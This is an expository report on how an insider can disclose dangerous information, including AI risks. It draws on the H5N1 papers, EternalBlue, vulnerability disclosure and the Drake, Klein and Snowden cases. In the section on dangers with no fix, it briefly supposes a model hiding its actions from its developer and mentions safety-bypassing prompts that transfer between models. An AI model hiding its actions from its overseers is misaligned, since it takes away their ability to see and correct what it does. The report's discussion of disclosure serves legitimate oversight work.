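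Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as holders of the secret, though far fewer probably knew. But he could study only exposed secrets, which pushes the estimates up. So the formula is more useful for comparing a short list of recipients with a long one than for predicting a leak.

It also assumes that leaks are independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper using Grimes's model, states this assumption explicitly. Real leaks often happen together. Suppose that 400 officials never talk, but all of them can open a report in the same database, and hackers have a 0.5 percent chance of getting into it each year. Each official's copy is as likely to leak as before, but because the copies all leak together, the total chance is 0.5 percent instead of 86.5 percent. However, a successful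 hacker also gets every other report in the database.

Grimes's model omits theft by outsiders, which may be the main danger for a small group. If 20 people each have the highest chance of leaking in his model, and their database has a 3 percent chance of a break-in, the total chance of a leak is about 3.5 percent. Storing the report on a computer with no network connection might lower that figure, while vetting the 20 people more carefully would barely change it.

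An insider who discloses information is easier to identify when few people have seen it. If only five people saw a test result and it reaches a regulator, the employer has five suspects. She may be safer waiting until more colleagues have seen the result, if the danger allows it, even though each new reader makes the result harder to keep secret.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in people. H5N1 rarely infects humans and almost never passes between them, but about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections had died by then. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild infections may never see a doctor.

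The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes how Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took the H1N1 virus that caused the 2009 pandemic and replaced one of its surface proteins with a modified version from H5N1. The hybrid spread between ferrets in separate cages but didn't kill them, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it.

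Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the genes of H5N1, infected a ferret with it, and used virus from the sick animal to infect another. After several rounds, the virus could travel between cages, and five genetic changes were enough to give it this ability.

Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

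The board explained its reasons in a statement that appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The members wanted to withhold the methods because they thought the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude". They thought publishing the basic finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, would be enough to make governments prepare.

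In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including flu researchers and officials from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and the redacted papers and concluded that redaction was "not viable". The American board, NSABB, met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

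The majority argued that the revised papers wouldn't soon help anyone make a virus that was highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Laboratories that monitor bird flu might use the list of mutations to spot a dangerous strain early, and all five of Fouchier's mutations had already appeared separately in natural viruses. The majority also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information. Under a 2011 agreement, countries provide virus samples in return for a share in the benefits of the research.

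The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe a virus that was both airborne and highly dangerous. They doubted that monitoring could catch such a strain before it spread. Natural viruses might also evolve differently from laboratory ones, so a list of mutations could distract people from more important ones.

Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that a leaked letter made public a complaint to NIH from Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters. Osterholm complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce its result, with too many speakers who did this kind of research. He also called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that an NIH official rejected the charge of bias.

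### Why partial redaction failed

The board changed its mind partly because nobody could make its original plan work. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) quotes Kenneth Berns, a board member, as saying that there was no good international system for getting the details to people who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on". *Science* had asked for a written plan that would give the details to every responsible scientist who requested them. Someone would have had to decide which scientists counted as responsible and check that the recipients didn't pass the details on.

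WHO's flu network included more than 130 national centers, so access for three people at each would have meant about 400 people in total. If each person had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the information within a year, a leak in that time would have been very likely. Even at Grimes's highest estimate of the individual chance, the overall chance of a leak would have been only about 9 percent.

Export law also made it hard to share the papers with only some readers. Governments restrict the export of information that could help make weapons, but they exempt basic research that scientists share openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the exemption no longer applied once the researchers agreed to limit access. Foreign experts at the March meeting could read the revised papers only under special licenses, and they had to return their paper copies.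 In practice, the board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Dutch government applied its own export rules to Fouchier's paper until late April.

The participants in Geneva pointed out that neither team had used new methods, so a skilled virologist might have been able to work out the redacted details.

It is hard to say who was right about publication. No public evidence shows that anyone has misused either paper, but a small chance of a pandemic can be unacceptable even if the pandemic never happens. The case against improvising is clearer. NIH didn't realize how sensitive the results were until the teams had submitted their papers, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the country had no general policy for such research. An AI company that wants to share a dangerous test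 result only with trusted outsiders should choose them and get legal advice on export rules before it runs the test.

### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

The NSA's loss of its own hacking tools is the strongest evidence against assuming that security agencies keep secrets best.

For more than five years the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former employees quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* said some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept using the tool instead.

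In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were, or whether they hacked the agency or had help from an insider. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, but not the public, about the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Microsoft patched supported versions of Windows on March 14, 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

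On May 12, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while SC Magazine reported more than 300,000. That evening, a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more machines.

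The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Officials counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimates that the attack cost the health service £92 million, £19 million in lost care and the rest in computer support. The estimate is rough because nobody had systematically collected the costs. The department assumed, for example, that the health service lost 1 percent of a week's care. Estimates of the worldwide cost run into billions of dollars. A month after the attack, the Russian NotPetya attack used EternalBlue among other methods, and a White House assessment put its damage at about $10 billion.

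Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue from the NSA to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), he called for governments to report software flaws to the makers instead of storing them. Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* cites the NSA director's figure that the government discloses 91 percent of the flaws it finds, but this percentage doesn't show how dangerous the remaining flaws are. The flaw that EternalBlue exploited went undisclosed for five years.

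The NSA shared the blame. Microsoft had written the flawed software, and many of its customers still hadn't installed the patch two months after its release. England's health service had sent urgent alerts in March and April. Its inspectors had checked the computer security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years, which a newspaper could not have done. But it turned the flaw into a working weapon and stored it with others, so whoever stole the collection got many weapons at once. An insider can reduce this risk by describing a weakness without handing over a working attack, at least until the agency explains why it needs one and how it will store it. The late warning to Microsoft also helped, because the March patch protected everyone who had installed it against EternalBlue.

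### Breaches at civilian bodies

Civilian offices have a poor record too. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Many of them had applied for security clearances, so the civilian office's computers had held the secrets of intelligence and military staff.

In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' financial results before the public could. The SEC later accused them and a group of traders of making more than $4 million from the information. In January 2024 intruders got into a system that held chemical plants' security assessments, run by the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had copied the files but warned that they might have seen them. An AI regulator that collects reports on dangerous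 models will hold information that is similarly attractive to hackers.

These cases don't show which kind of recipient is safer, because civilian bodies often have to announce a breach, while an intelligence agency may keep one secret. A foreign spy who copies a report also has no reason to publish it. Security agencies probably still protect a dangerous method better than regulators do, because they more strictly control who can read it and where it is stored. But the gap may be smaller than the agencies' reputation suggests.

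A regulator may be the better choice for keeping the insider's name secret. The SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer, and the EU's AI Office accepts them too. Hackers can't steal a name the regulator never had, though the report may still contain clues to the insider's identity.

### Telling whoever can fix it first

Software researchers share dangerous information through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the party able to fix it, usually the software's maker, in private and sets a deadline. The public gets the details once a repair is available or the deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, gives makers 90 days. If they release a repair in time, it normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. When attackers are already using the flaw, it gives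 the maker only seven days.

The deadline discourages companies from ignoring a private warning and shortens how long people must keep the secret. If 20 people hold the secret and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak within 90 days is about 2.4 percent.

Keeping a secret gets harder when many companies have to prepare fixes. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processor design that could let one program read another's private data. The companies planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes in the public code of Linux, a widely used operating system, and worked out roughly what the programmers were fixing. The companies had to announce the flaws on January 3 instead. Intel hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team beforehand.

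AI flaws can also affect many companies, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security groups and databases. The forms asked for 7 to 53 pieces of information, and recipients seldom passed reports on to others who needed them. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, so an employee who used one of the others would leave her name in another database.

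Longpre and colleagues built one form that can send a report to several developers and coordinators at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centers where organizations could subscribe to reports on particular topics. Meta, for example, would receive reports about its Llama models. Either system would help more companies fix a flaw they share. But each additional subscriber could leak the report, so a center should send a working attack only to those who need it to fix the flaw, and a summary to everyone else.

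### Dangers nobody can fix yet

Coordinated disclosure works best when someone can repair the flaw before the deadline. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have made little progress in more than a decade of work on adversarial examples, such as slightly altered pictures that fool an image classifier. If a researcher publishes an attack method after 90 days and no repair exists, attackers can use it while users have nothing to install. But if she promises never to publish, the company has less reason to act.

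She could set a deadline for a decision instead. A company that can't repair a model can still withdraw it, restrict what it may do or watch its users more closely. But if it has released the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Some repairs also take far longer than 90 days. For example, owners of computer systems may need years to replace the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found to be weak in 2026.

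It also matters whether the details would help an attacker. A prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen should stay secret for as long as it works. But if a model hides its actions from its developer, the lack of a fix is a reason to tell more people, because someone outside the company might find one.

Software makers usually want to repair a flaw once they know about it, but an AI company may already know about a danger and have decided to accept it, so a private report would add nothing new. An outside researcher may be free to publish once a deadline passes, but an employee who did so would usually lack legal protection. Her deadline is more credible if she threatens to make a protected report to a regulator instead. Outside evaluators can negotiate the right to publish their findings after a fixed period before they agree to test the model.

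## Who holds the recipient to account

A deadline can push a company to act on a warning, but a journalist, regulator or security agency can also sit on one. How far an insider can rely on any of them depends partly on what happens when they do nothing. Accountability here comes down to four questions:

- Must the recipient respond?
- Can the insider learn the result?
- Can an outside body review what the recipient did?
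- Can the public correct a failure?

### Answers for each recipient

| Question | Journalists | Civilian regulators | Security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must they respond? | No | In the EU, yes; in California, no | Inspectors general must assess some complaints; staff who take tips need not reply |
| Can the insider learn the result? | Yes, but not always the reasons | In the EU, usually; in California, not necessarily | Often not, because the result may be secret |
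| Can an outside body review it? | Almost never | Inspectors general, legislators and ombudsmen can; courts seldom do | Inspectors general and congressional committees can, mostly in secret |
| Can the public correct a failure? | Yes, if the insider finds another outlet | Yes, through elections and new laws, if people hear of it | Only once the secret is out |

Although the press holds other institutions to account, no one has much power to review its own decisions. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. An American court would not order an editor to run a whistleblower's story either.

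In 2004 reporters at The New York Times learned that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The Bush administration told the editors that publication would help terrorists, and they held the story for more than a year, until after a presidential election. They published it in December 2005, shortly before one of the reporters, James Risen, was due to reveal the program in a book. According to The Intercept (2014), the prospect of the book forced the paper to reconsider.

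A source has more power over a journalist who breaks a promise. Dan Cohen, who worked on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging records about an opposing candidate on condition that they not name him as the source. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't bar his lawsuit, and he eventually won $200,000.

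Courts also leave regulators largely free not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs not approved for executions. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An AI company employee whose evidence the Federal Trade Commission ignored would face the same presumption. She could still complain to the commission's inspector general or to a legislator. In Europe, she could ask the European Ombudsman, which can only recommend a remedy, to investigate how the AI Office handled her report.

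Inspectors general are the main check on security agencies available to an insider, but the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone. *I Know Just How Bad the Signalgate Report Is for Pentagon Pete*, by Greenblatt, one of those dismissed, describes how the next Pentagon inspector general still investigated Secretary Hegseth for sharing sensitive information about a military attack. So the office can retain some independence after mass dismissals, though an official there now knows that a critical report might lead to dismissal.

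### The complaint about Trailblazer

Surveillance cases are a hard test of these checks because the records are secret and the agencies have a lot to lose. One of the best-documented cases began with a dispute over software.

In the late 1990s William Binney, an NSA mathematician, led a team that built ThinThread, a system for sifting internet and telephone traffic. Eddington (2016), in *When CIA and NSA Workers Blow the Whistle, Congress Plays Deaf*, describes it as cheap and able to separate out and discard innocent Americans' communications. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, chose Trailblazer, a much more expensive system from outside contractors. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), Hayden's account is that lawyers feared ThinThread would collect too much American data and that it might not work on a global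 scale.

Binney and his colleagues Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis retired at the end of October 2001. According to the Cato Institute, they feared that the NSA was turning their technology on Americans, and they failed to get a hearing from the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. In September 2002 they and Diane Roark, a Republican staffer who had monitored the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, alleged waste, fraud and abuse in Trailblazer in a complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general. The audit that followed therefore examined how the NSA bought software, not whether its surveillance was legal.

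Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the NSA, became a source for the auditors. By his own account, he visited their temporary office at NSA headquarters about 12 times over 18 months. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* later found that he had helped the auditors get information that staff running the two programs had not readily provided.

The inspector general finished the audit in December 2004, 27 months after the complaint, and it largely supported the complainants. According to Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*, the auditors concluded that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently and might be building a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more.

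An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) records that NSA managers rejected two of the recommendations, only partly accepted the other four, and called parts of the draft wrong or misleading. Many people the auditors interviewed asked to stay anonymous because they feared reprisals from managers. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after reportedly spending more than $1 billion on it. The public could not read the audit until June 2011, when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

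The complainants got an independent investigation and a favorable finding, which is more than most whistleblowers get. But the finding was secret, so neither voters nor most legislators could ask the NSA why it continued Trailblazer.

### The FBI searches and Drake's prosecution

After The New York Times revealed the wiretapping program, the FBI looked for the newspaper's sources. On July 26, 2007, agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark. Prosecutors never charged any of them. A Justice Department lawyer, Thomas Tamm, later said publicly that he had been one of the sources.

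In 2006, more than a year after the audit, Drake began talking to a Baltimore Sun reporter about a different subject, waste at the NSA. FBI agents searched his home on November 28, 2007. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, he admitted giving the reporter unclassified information and acknowledged that some of what he gave might have been classified. The NSA suspended his access to classified information and, in April 2008, told him it intended to revoke his clearance and dismiss him. He resigned two days later.

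In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts. Five were under the Espionage Act, for illegally keeping secret documents, and the rest were for obstructing the investigation and lying to agents. According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with the help he gave the auditors. Drake was investigated because he had talked to a reporter, but much of the prosecutors' case rested on papers from his official complaint.

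In June 2011, just before trial, the government dropped all ten counts in its felony case against Thomas Drake, and he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses* explains that the judge had ruled that Drake couldn't defend himself unless the government disclosed details of an NSA program, so prosecutors withdrew the evidence. Documents behind two other charges had been labeled unclassified when Drake saw them or had since been declassified.

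*Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes from the July 2011 sentencing. The prosecutor asked for a $50,000 fine to deter other government employees. Judge Richard Bennett refused, citing the "financial devastation" Drake had already suffered, and sentenced him to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service. Bennett called the delay of two and a half years between the search and the indictment unconscionable.

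Whether the inspector general's office betrayed Drake remains disputed. The audit report advertised a hotline and promised that the identity of each caller "is fully protected". The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) recounts allegations by John Crane, a former assistant inspector general, that colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department and withheld or perhaps destroyed evidence that could have helped him. Drake's lawyers had wanted the office's records of his cooperation, and Truthout's *Possible Pentagon Destruction of Evidence in NSA Leak Case Probed* describes the later dispute over what had happened to those records. The Justice Department's inspector general investigated, and in September 2018, after reviewing that work, the head of the federal office that handles whistleblower cases rejected Crane's charges,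 according to Government Executive (2018).

Drake also complained of retaliation. The Department of Defense Inspector General agreed that the law protected his disclosures to the auditors but found that they had not contributed to his punishment. The NSA officials who acted against him testified that they hadn't known about his role in the audit and were responding to the FBI investigation. Drake also claimed that the NSA had sidelined him in 2004 and 2005, but he first filed his complaint in December 2010, and the office considered those events too old to investigate. If he had filed while the auditors were still at work, the office would have found it harder to set that claim aside.

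### Mark Klein and Room 641A

Drake was a government official with a security clearance. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, was in a position much closer to an AI employee's. He worked for a private company, had no clearance and learned about a secret government program from the equipment he maintained.

In 2003 AT&T moved Klein to a building on Folsom Street in San Francisco, where the company's network connected to the rest of the internet. Devices called splitters copied the light signals passing through the fiber-optic cables. One copy went on to its destination, and the other went into Room 641A, which only people with NSA clearances could enter.

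Klein had recently retired when he read about the wiretapping program in December 2005 and realized that he had seen how part of it worked. On January 20, 2006, he rang the doorbell of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and offered what he knew, along with more than a hundred pages of AT&T diagrams and tables. Cohn, then EFF's legal director, recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’* that other people in the industry had hinted at large surveillance programs, but none would speak on the record or supply documents. EFF asked telecommunications experts whether the diagrams made sense, and they said the arrangement would be a reasonable way to monitor internet traffic.

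He still faced serious legal risks. AT&T threatened to sue him, though it never did. EFF found him separate lawyers because it represented AT&T's customers, whose interests might conflict with his. When EFF told the Justice Department that it had filed the documents in court, a government lawyer warned Cohn that papers could be classified even without markings, and that if these were, it was illegal for EFF to have them. An engineer at an AI company could receive the same warning about an unmarked diagram of a system her employer had built for an agency.

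Klein also took the documents to the Los Angeles Times. In an interview in Computerwoche's *The NSA wiretapping story that nobody wanted*, he says the paper planned a front-page story, discussed it with the government in February and told him at the end of March that it would not publish. He concluded that officials had stopped the story. The editor, Dean Baquet, denied that the government influenced the decision and said the paper couldn't figure out what was going on. Either explanation should worry an AI insider, and model evaluations can be even harder to follow than wiring diagrams. But Klein didn't have to rely on one newspaper, and The New York Times reported his account in April.

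### The lawsuits and the immunity law

EFF sued AT&T on January 31, 2006, in *Hepting v. AT&T*, and soon submitted a sworn statement from Klein. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker refused that summer, partly because the government and AT&T had already disclosed a good deal about their cooperation. More than 50 other lawsuits against telephone companies followed.

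Congress ended the lawsuits against the companies with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The act required judges to dismiss such a case if the attorney general certified certain facts, for example that the president had authorized the surveillance and the government had told the company it was lawful. The certification could be secret. Supporters argued that the companies had helped in good faith after September 11 and that lawsuits would discourage them from helping again. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against an amendment to remove the immunity. According to EFF, the attorney general filed his certification in September 2008, a judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of other cases in June 2009, and the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2012.

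The immunity didn't cover the government, so EFF also sued the NSA, in *Jewel v. NSA*. In 2012 Binney, Wiebe and Drake gave statements in support, which EFF's *FAQ on NSA spying* describes as confirming Klein's evidence. But in 2015 a judge ruled that Klein couldn't establish from his own knowledge what happened inside the secret room, since he had never worked there. The rest of the case failed too, because judges held that the customers couldn't prove, without exposing state secrets, that the NSA had intercepted their messages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

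Klein gave documents, sworn testimony and a plausible technical explanation to the public, but no court ever ruled on whether the program he exposed was legal. EFF wrote after his death that Congress and the courts had let him down, though it credited him with helping to bring about numerous reforms. Publicity couldn't make elected officials agree with Klein, but it did make them answer for their position. Congress had to debate the surveillance in public and vote on it, and the 2008 law ordered inspectors general to review the original program. They published an unclassified summary the next year.

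His experience also shows the limits of what a technician can prove. An AI engineer who installs a model on an agency's network may be able to show that the agency has connected it to a database of private messages, but not how analysts use it. A lawsuit could fail without that information, so a body with the power to inspect the agency's work, such as an inspector general, may be able to do more with her evidence than a court can.

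### Edward Snowden's disclosures

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for the NSA contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a large archive of secret documents. WGBH's *New York Times Editor Losing Snowden Scoop Really Painful* (2014) reports that he avoided The New York Times because he didn't trust it, and that its decision to hold the wiretapping story was an important reason. He went instead to reporters who published in The Guardian and The Washington Post. The Times lost the biggest intelligence story in decades because of its delay, and losing a story like this is about the closest a newspaper comes to being penalized for withholding one.

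On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published a secret court order that required Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The next day, The Guardian and The Washington Post described PRISM, under which the NSA obtained the emails and other messages of foreign targets from companies such as Google and Facebook. Later stories showed that the NSA was secretly tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers.

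Outsiders had been reviewing the telephone program for years. A special surveillance court had approved it since 2006, but the judges heard only the government's side. The congressional intelligence committees also knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, had warned since 2011 that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules kept him from saying what it was.

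Ordinary courts had been unable to help. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a related program in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications. The Verizon order let the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, show that the NSA was collecting its telephone records, and it sued within a week.

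In December 2013 a judge in Washington found the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records probably unconstitutional, and 11 days later a judge in New York upheld it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorized the program, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the program. The telephone companies kept the records instead, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search them for particular numbers. The act also let the surveillance court hear from independent lawyers and required the government to publish the court's important rulings, in summary if necessary. In 2020 another appeals court held that the old program had broken the law.

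The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the telephone program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. But the board judged PRISM valuable and lawful at its core, and Congress let it continue. The telephone program was the only one Snowden exposed that gave the courts and Congress a clear reason to agree with him.

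### The committee's case against Snowden

In September 2016 the House Intelligence Committee unanimously approved its report on Snowden, *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures*. It released a summary immediately and a redacted version of the full report that December. The report's two main charges are that Snowden did enormous damage and that he ignored official channels.

The House Intelligence Committee said that Edward Snowden had removed 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with privacy. A Pentagon review found 13 high-risk issues, and the committee warned that American troops would be in more danger in a future conflict if Russia or China had some of the information. The government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage.

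The committee found no evidence for Snowden's claim that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials. He had once contacted the CIA's inspector general, but about training and management. In April 2013 he asked NSA lawyers whether executive orders ranked equally with statutes, and did not follow up after they replied. According to the committee, he began his mass downloads in July 2012, two weeks after a reprimand over an argument with managers.

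To avoid interfering with a possible trial, the committee's staff didn't interview Snowden or his co-workers. They talked instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The committee also said that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services, a charge that Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016) criticizes as unsupported. Much of the relevant section is blacked out in the public version, so readers can't judge which is right.

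Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the archive, replied in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee’s Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, acknowledging his own stake in the dispute. He cited records contradicting the committee's claims about Snowden's schooling and army injury, and pointed out that senior intelligence officials could only guess how many documents Snowden had taken. Gellman accepted that the disclosures had done some damage but thought they had done much more good. He also questioned what should count as damage. After his newspaper revealed that the NSA was tapping the links between data centers, companies encrypted those links, which made surveillance harder but protected their customers.

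Neither side is entirely right about whether the law protected Snowden. The committee said that existing laws did. In *House Intel Claim that Snowden Had Whistleblower Protection Is False and Misleading*, the whistleblower lawyer Colapinto (2016) objects that the 1998 act on intelligence complaints gave Snowden no remedy for retaliation, and the committee's full report largely concedes this. Colapinto adds that Congress removed protection from intelligence contractors' staff in late 2012. The committee replies in a footnote that this change took effect only in July 2013, after Snowden had gone public.

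The committee seems to be right about the date, but that doesn't help its case much. As the committee describes the older law, it protected contractors' employees who reported a violation related to a Defense Department contract, and the committee itself says Snowden's objections were unrelated to any such contract. The committee also relied on a Pentagon regulation directing senior officials to prevent retaliation, but Snowden would then have depended for protection on the department he was accusing. He knew what had happened to Drake, and according to The Intercept, he said colleagues had warned him that he was "playing with fire".

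Even if Snowden had been fully protected, a complaint to the committee might have achieved little, because its leaders already knew about the telephone program and supported it. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the intelligence committees had failed to understand or represent the full range of public concern about surveillance. Official channels work best when the overseers don't already know the facts. If they know and approve, an insider needs either new evidence that changes their minds or a wider audience.

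None of this justifies taking all the documents Snowden took. The Verizon order alone revealed the telephone program and gave the American Civil Liberties Union grounds to sue. If he had disclosed only that order and the legal reasoning behind the program, he could probably have brought about much of the 2015 reform with far less risk to other intelligence work. Similarly, an AI employee who wants to expose one illegal use of a model may not need to copy a whole server.

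### What famous cases leave out

People know about Drake, Klein and Snowden because their cases became public, so their experience is a poor guide to how official channels usually work. Suppose that agencies deal properly with 95 of every 100 confidential complaints and that the other five complainants go to the press. Every case the public hears about would be a failure, but the same would be true if the agencies dealt properly with only five complaints in 100. The famous cases therefore can't show how often agencies deal with complaints properly.

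Journalists see the same skewed sample. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a reporter who covered the Snowden documents for The Guardian, notes that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with tried official channels before going to the press. But someone who got a good answer from an inspector general would have had no reason to call him. The House Intelligence Committee sees a different sample. It says it "routinely receives disclosures" from intelligence contractors, but doesn't say how many it resolved or what happened to the people who made them.

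Some successful complaints become public. In December 2025, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Administrative Investigations* announced that the office had upheld a complaint of retaliation at the U.S. Army War College, though few people outside the military are likely to remember the case.

Failed public disclosures are also hard to see. Histories of whistleblowing leave out the industry contacts who told EFF about surveillance but wouldn't go on the record, and the people whose documents an editor never used. Klein might have been left out too if he had approached only the Los Angeles Times. Comparing Snowden's success with Drake's ordeal therefore makes the press look better than it would if every failed disclosure were counted.

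In all three cases, the insider was accusing a security agency or a company working for one. The agencies had their own conduct to defend and controlled the evidence. An AI employee who reports that foreign spies are stealing model weights accuses nobody in the American government, so the surveillance cases are a poor guide to how the FBI would treat her. They are most relevant if she has found an agency misusing AI.

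Even so, the three cases show how particular checks can fail, regardless of how often complaints that stayed secret succeeded. An inspector general confirmed a complaint but could not make an agency change course. Congress took away the legal claim that a whistleblower's evidence supported. A secret court approved a program that other judges rejected after hearing from both sides.

Better statistics would make that rate easier to estimate. Snowden asked for "a public record of success stories", and AIWI wants AI companies to publish how often employees use their internal reporting systems and how the cases end. An agency could also publish, without revealing secrets, how many complaints it received, how long it took to answer them, how many it upheld and how many complainants later reported retaliation.

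## Using several channels in order

An insider can warn several recipients in turn, such as a manager, then a regulator and finally a journalist, and tell each of them a different amount. Staged disclosure means planning in advance who hears first, how much detail each recipient gets, and what would have to happen before she tells the next one. The order matters because each report changes her position. A manager who hears about a danger may fix it, but if a regulator starts asking questions a month later, the manager may also guess that she prompted them.

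### How insiders usually proceed

Most of what researchers know about whistleblowers comes from cases that became public. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, covers 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and the steps the person took. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

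Half of the 30 people first reported the problem inside their organization and half outside it. At least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside. At least two thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77 percent reported while they still had the job. At least 43 percent feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

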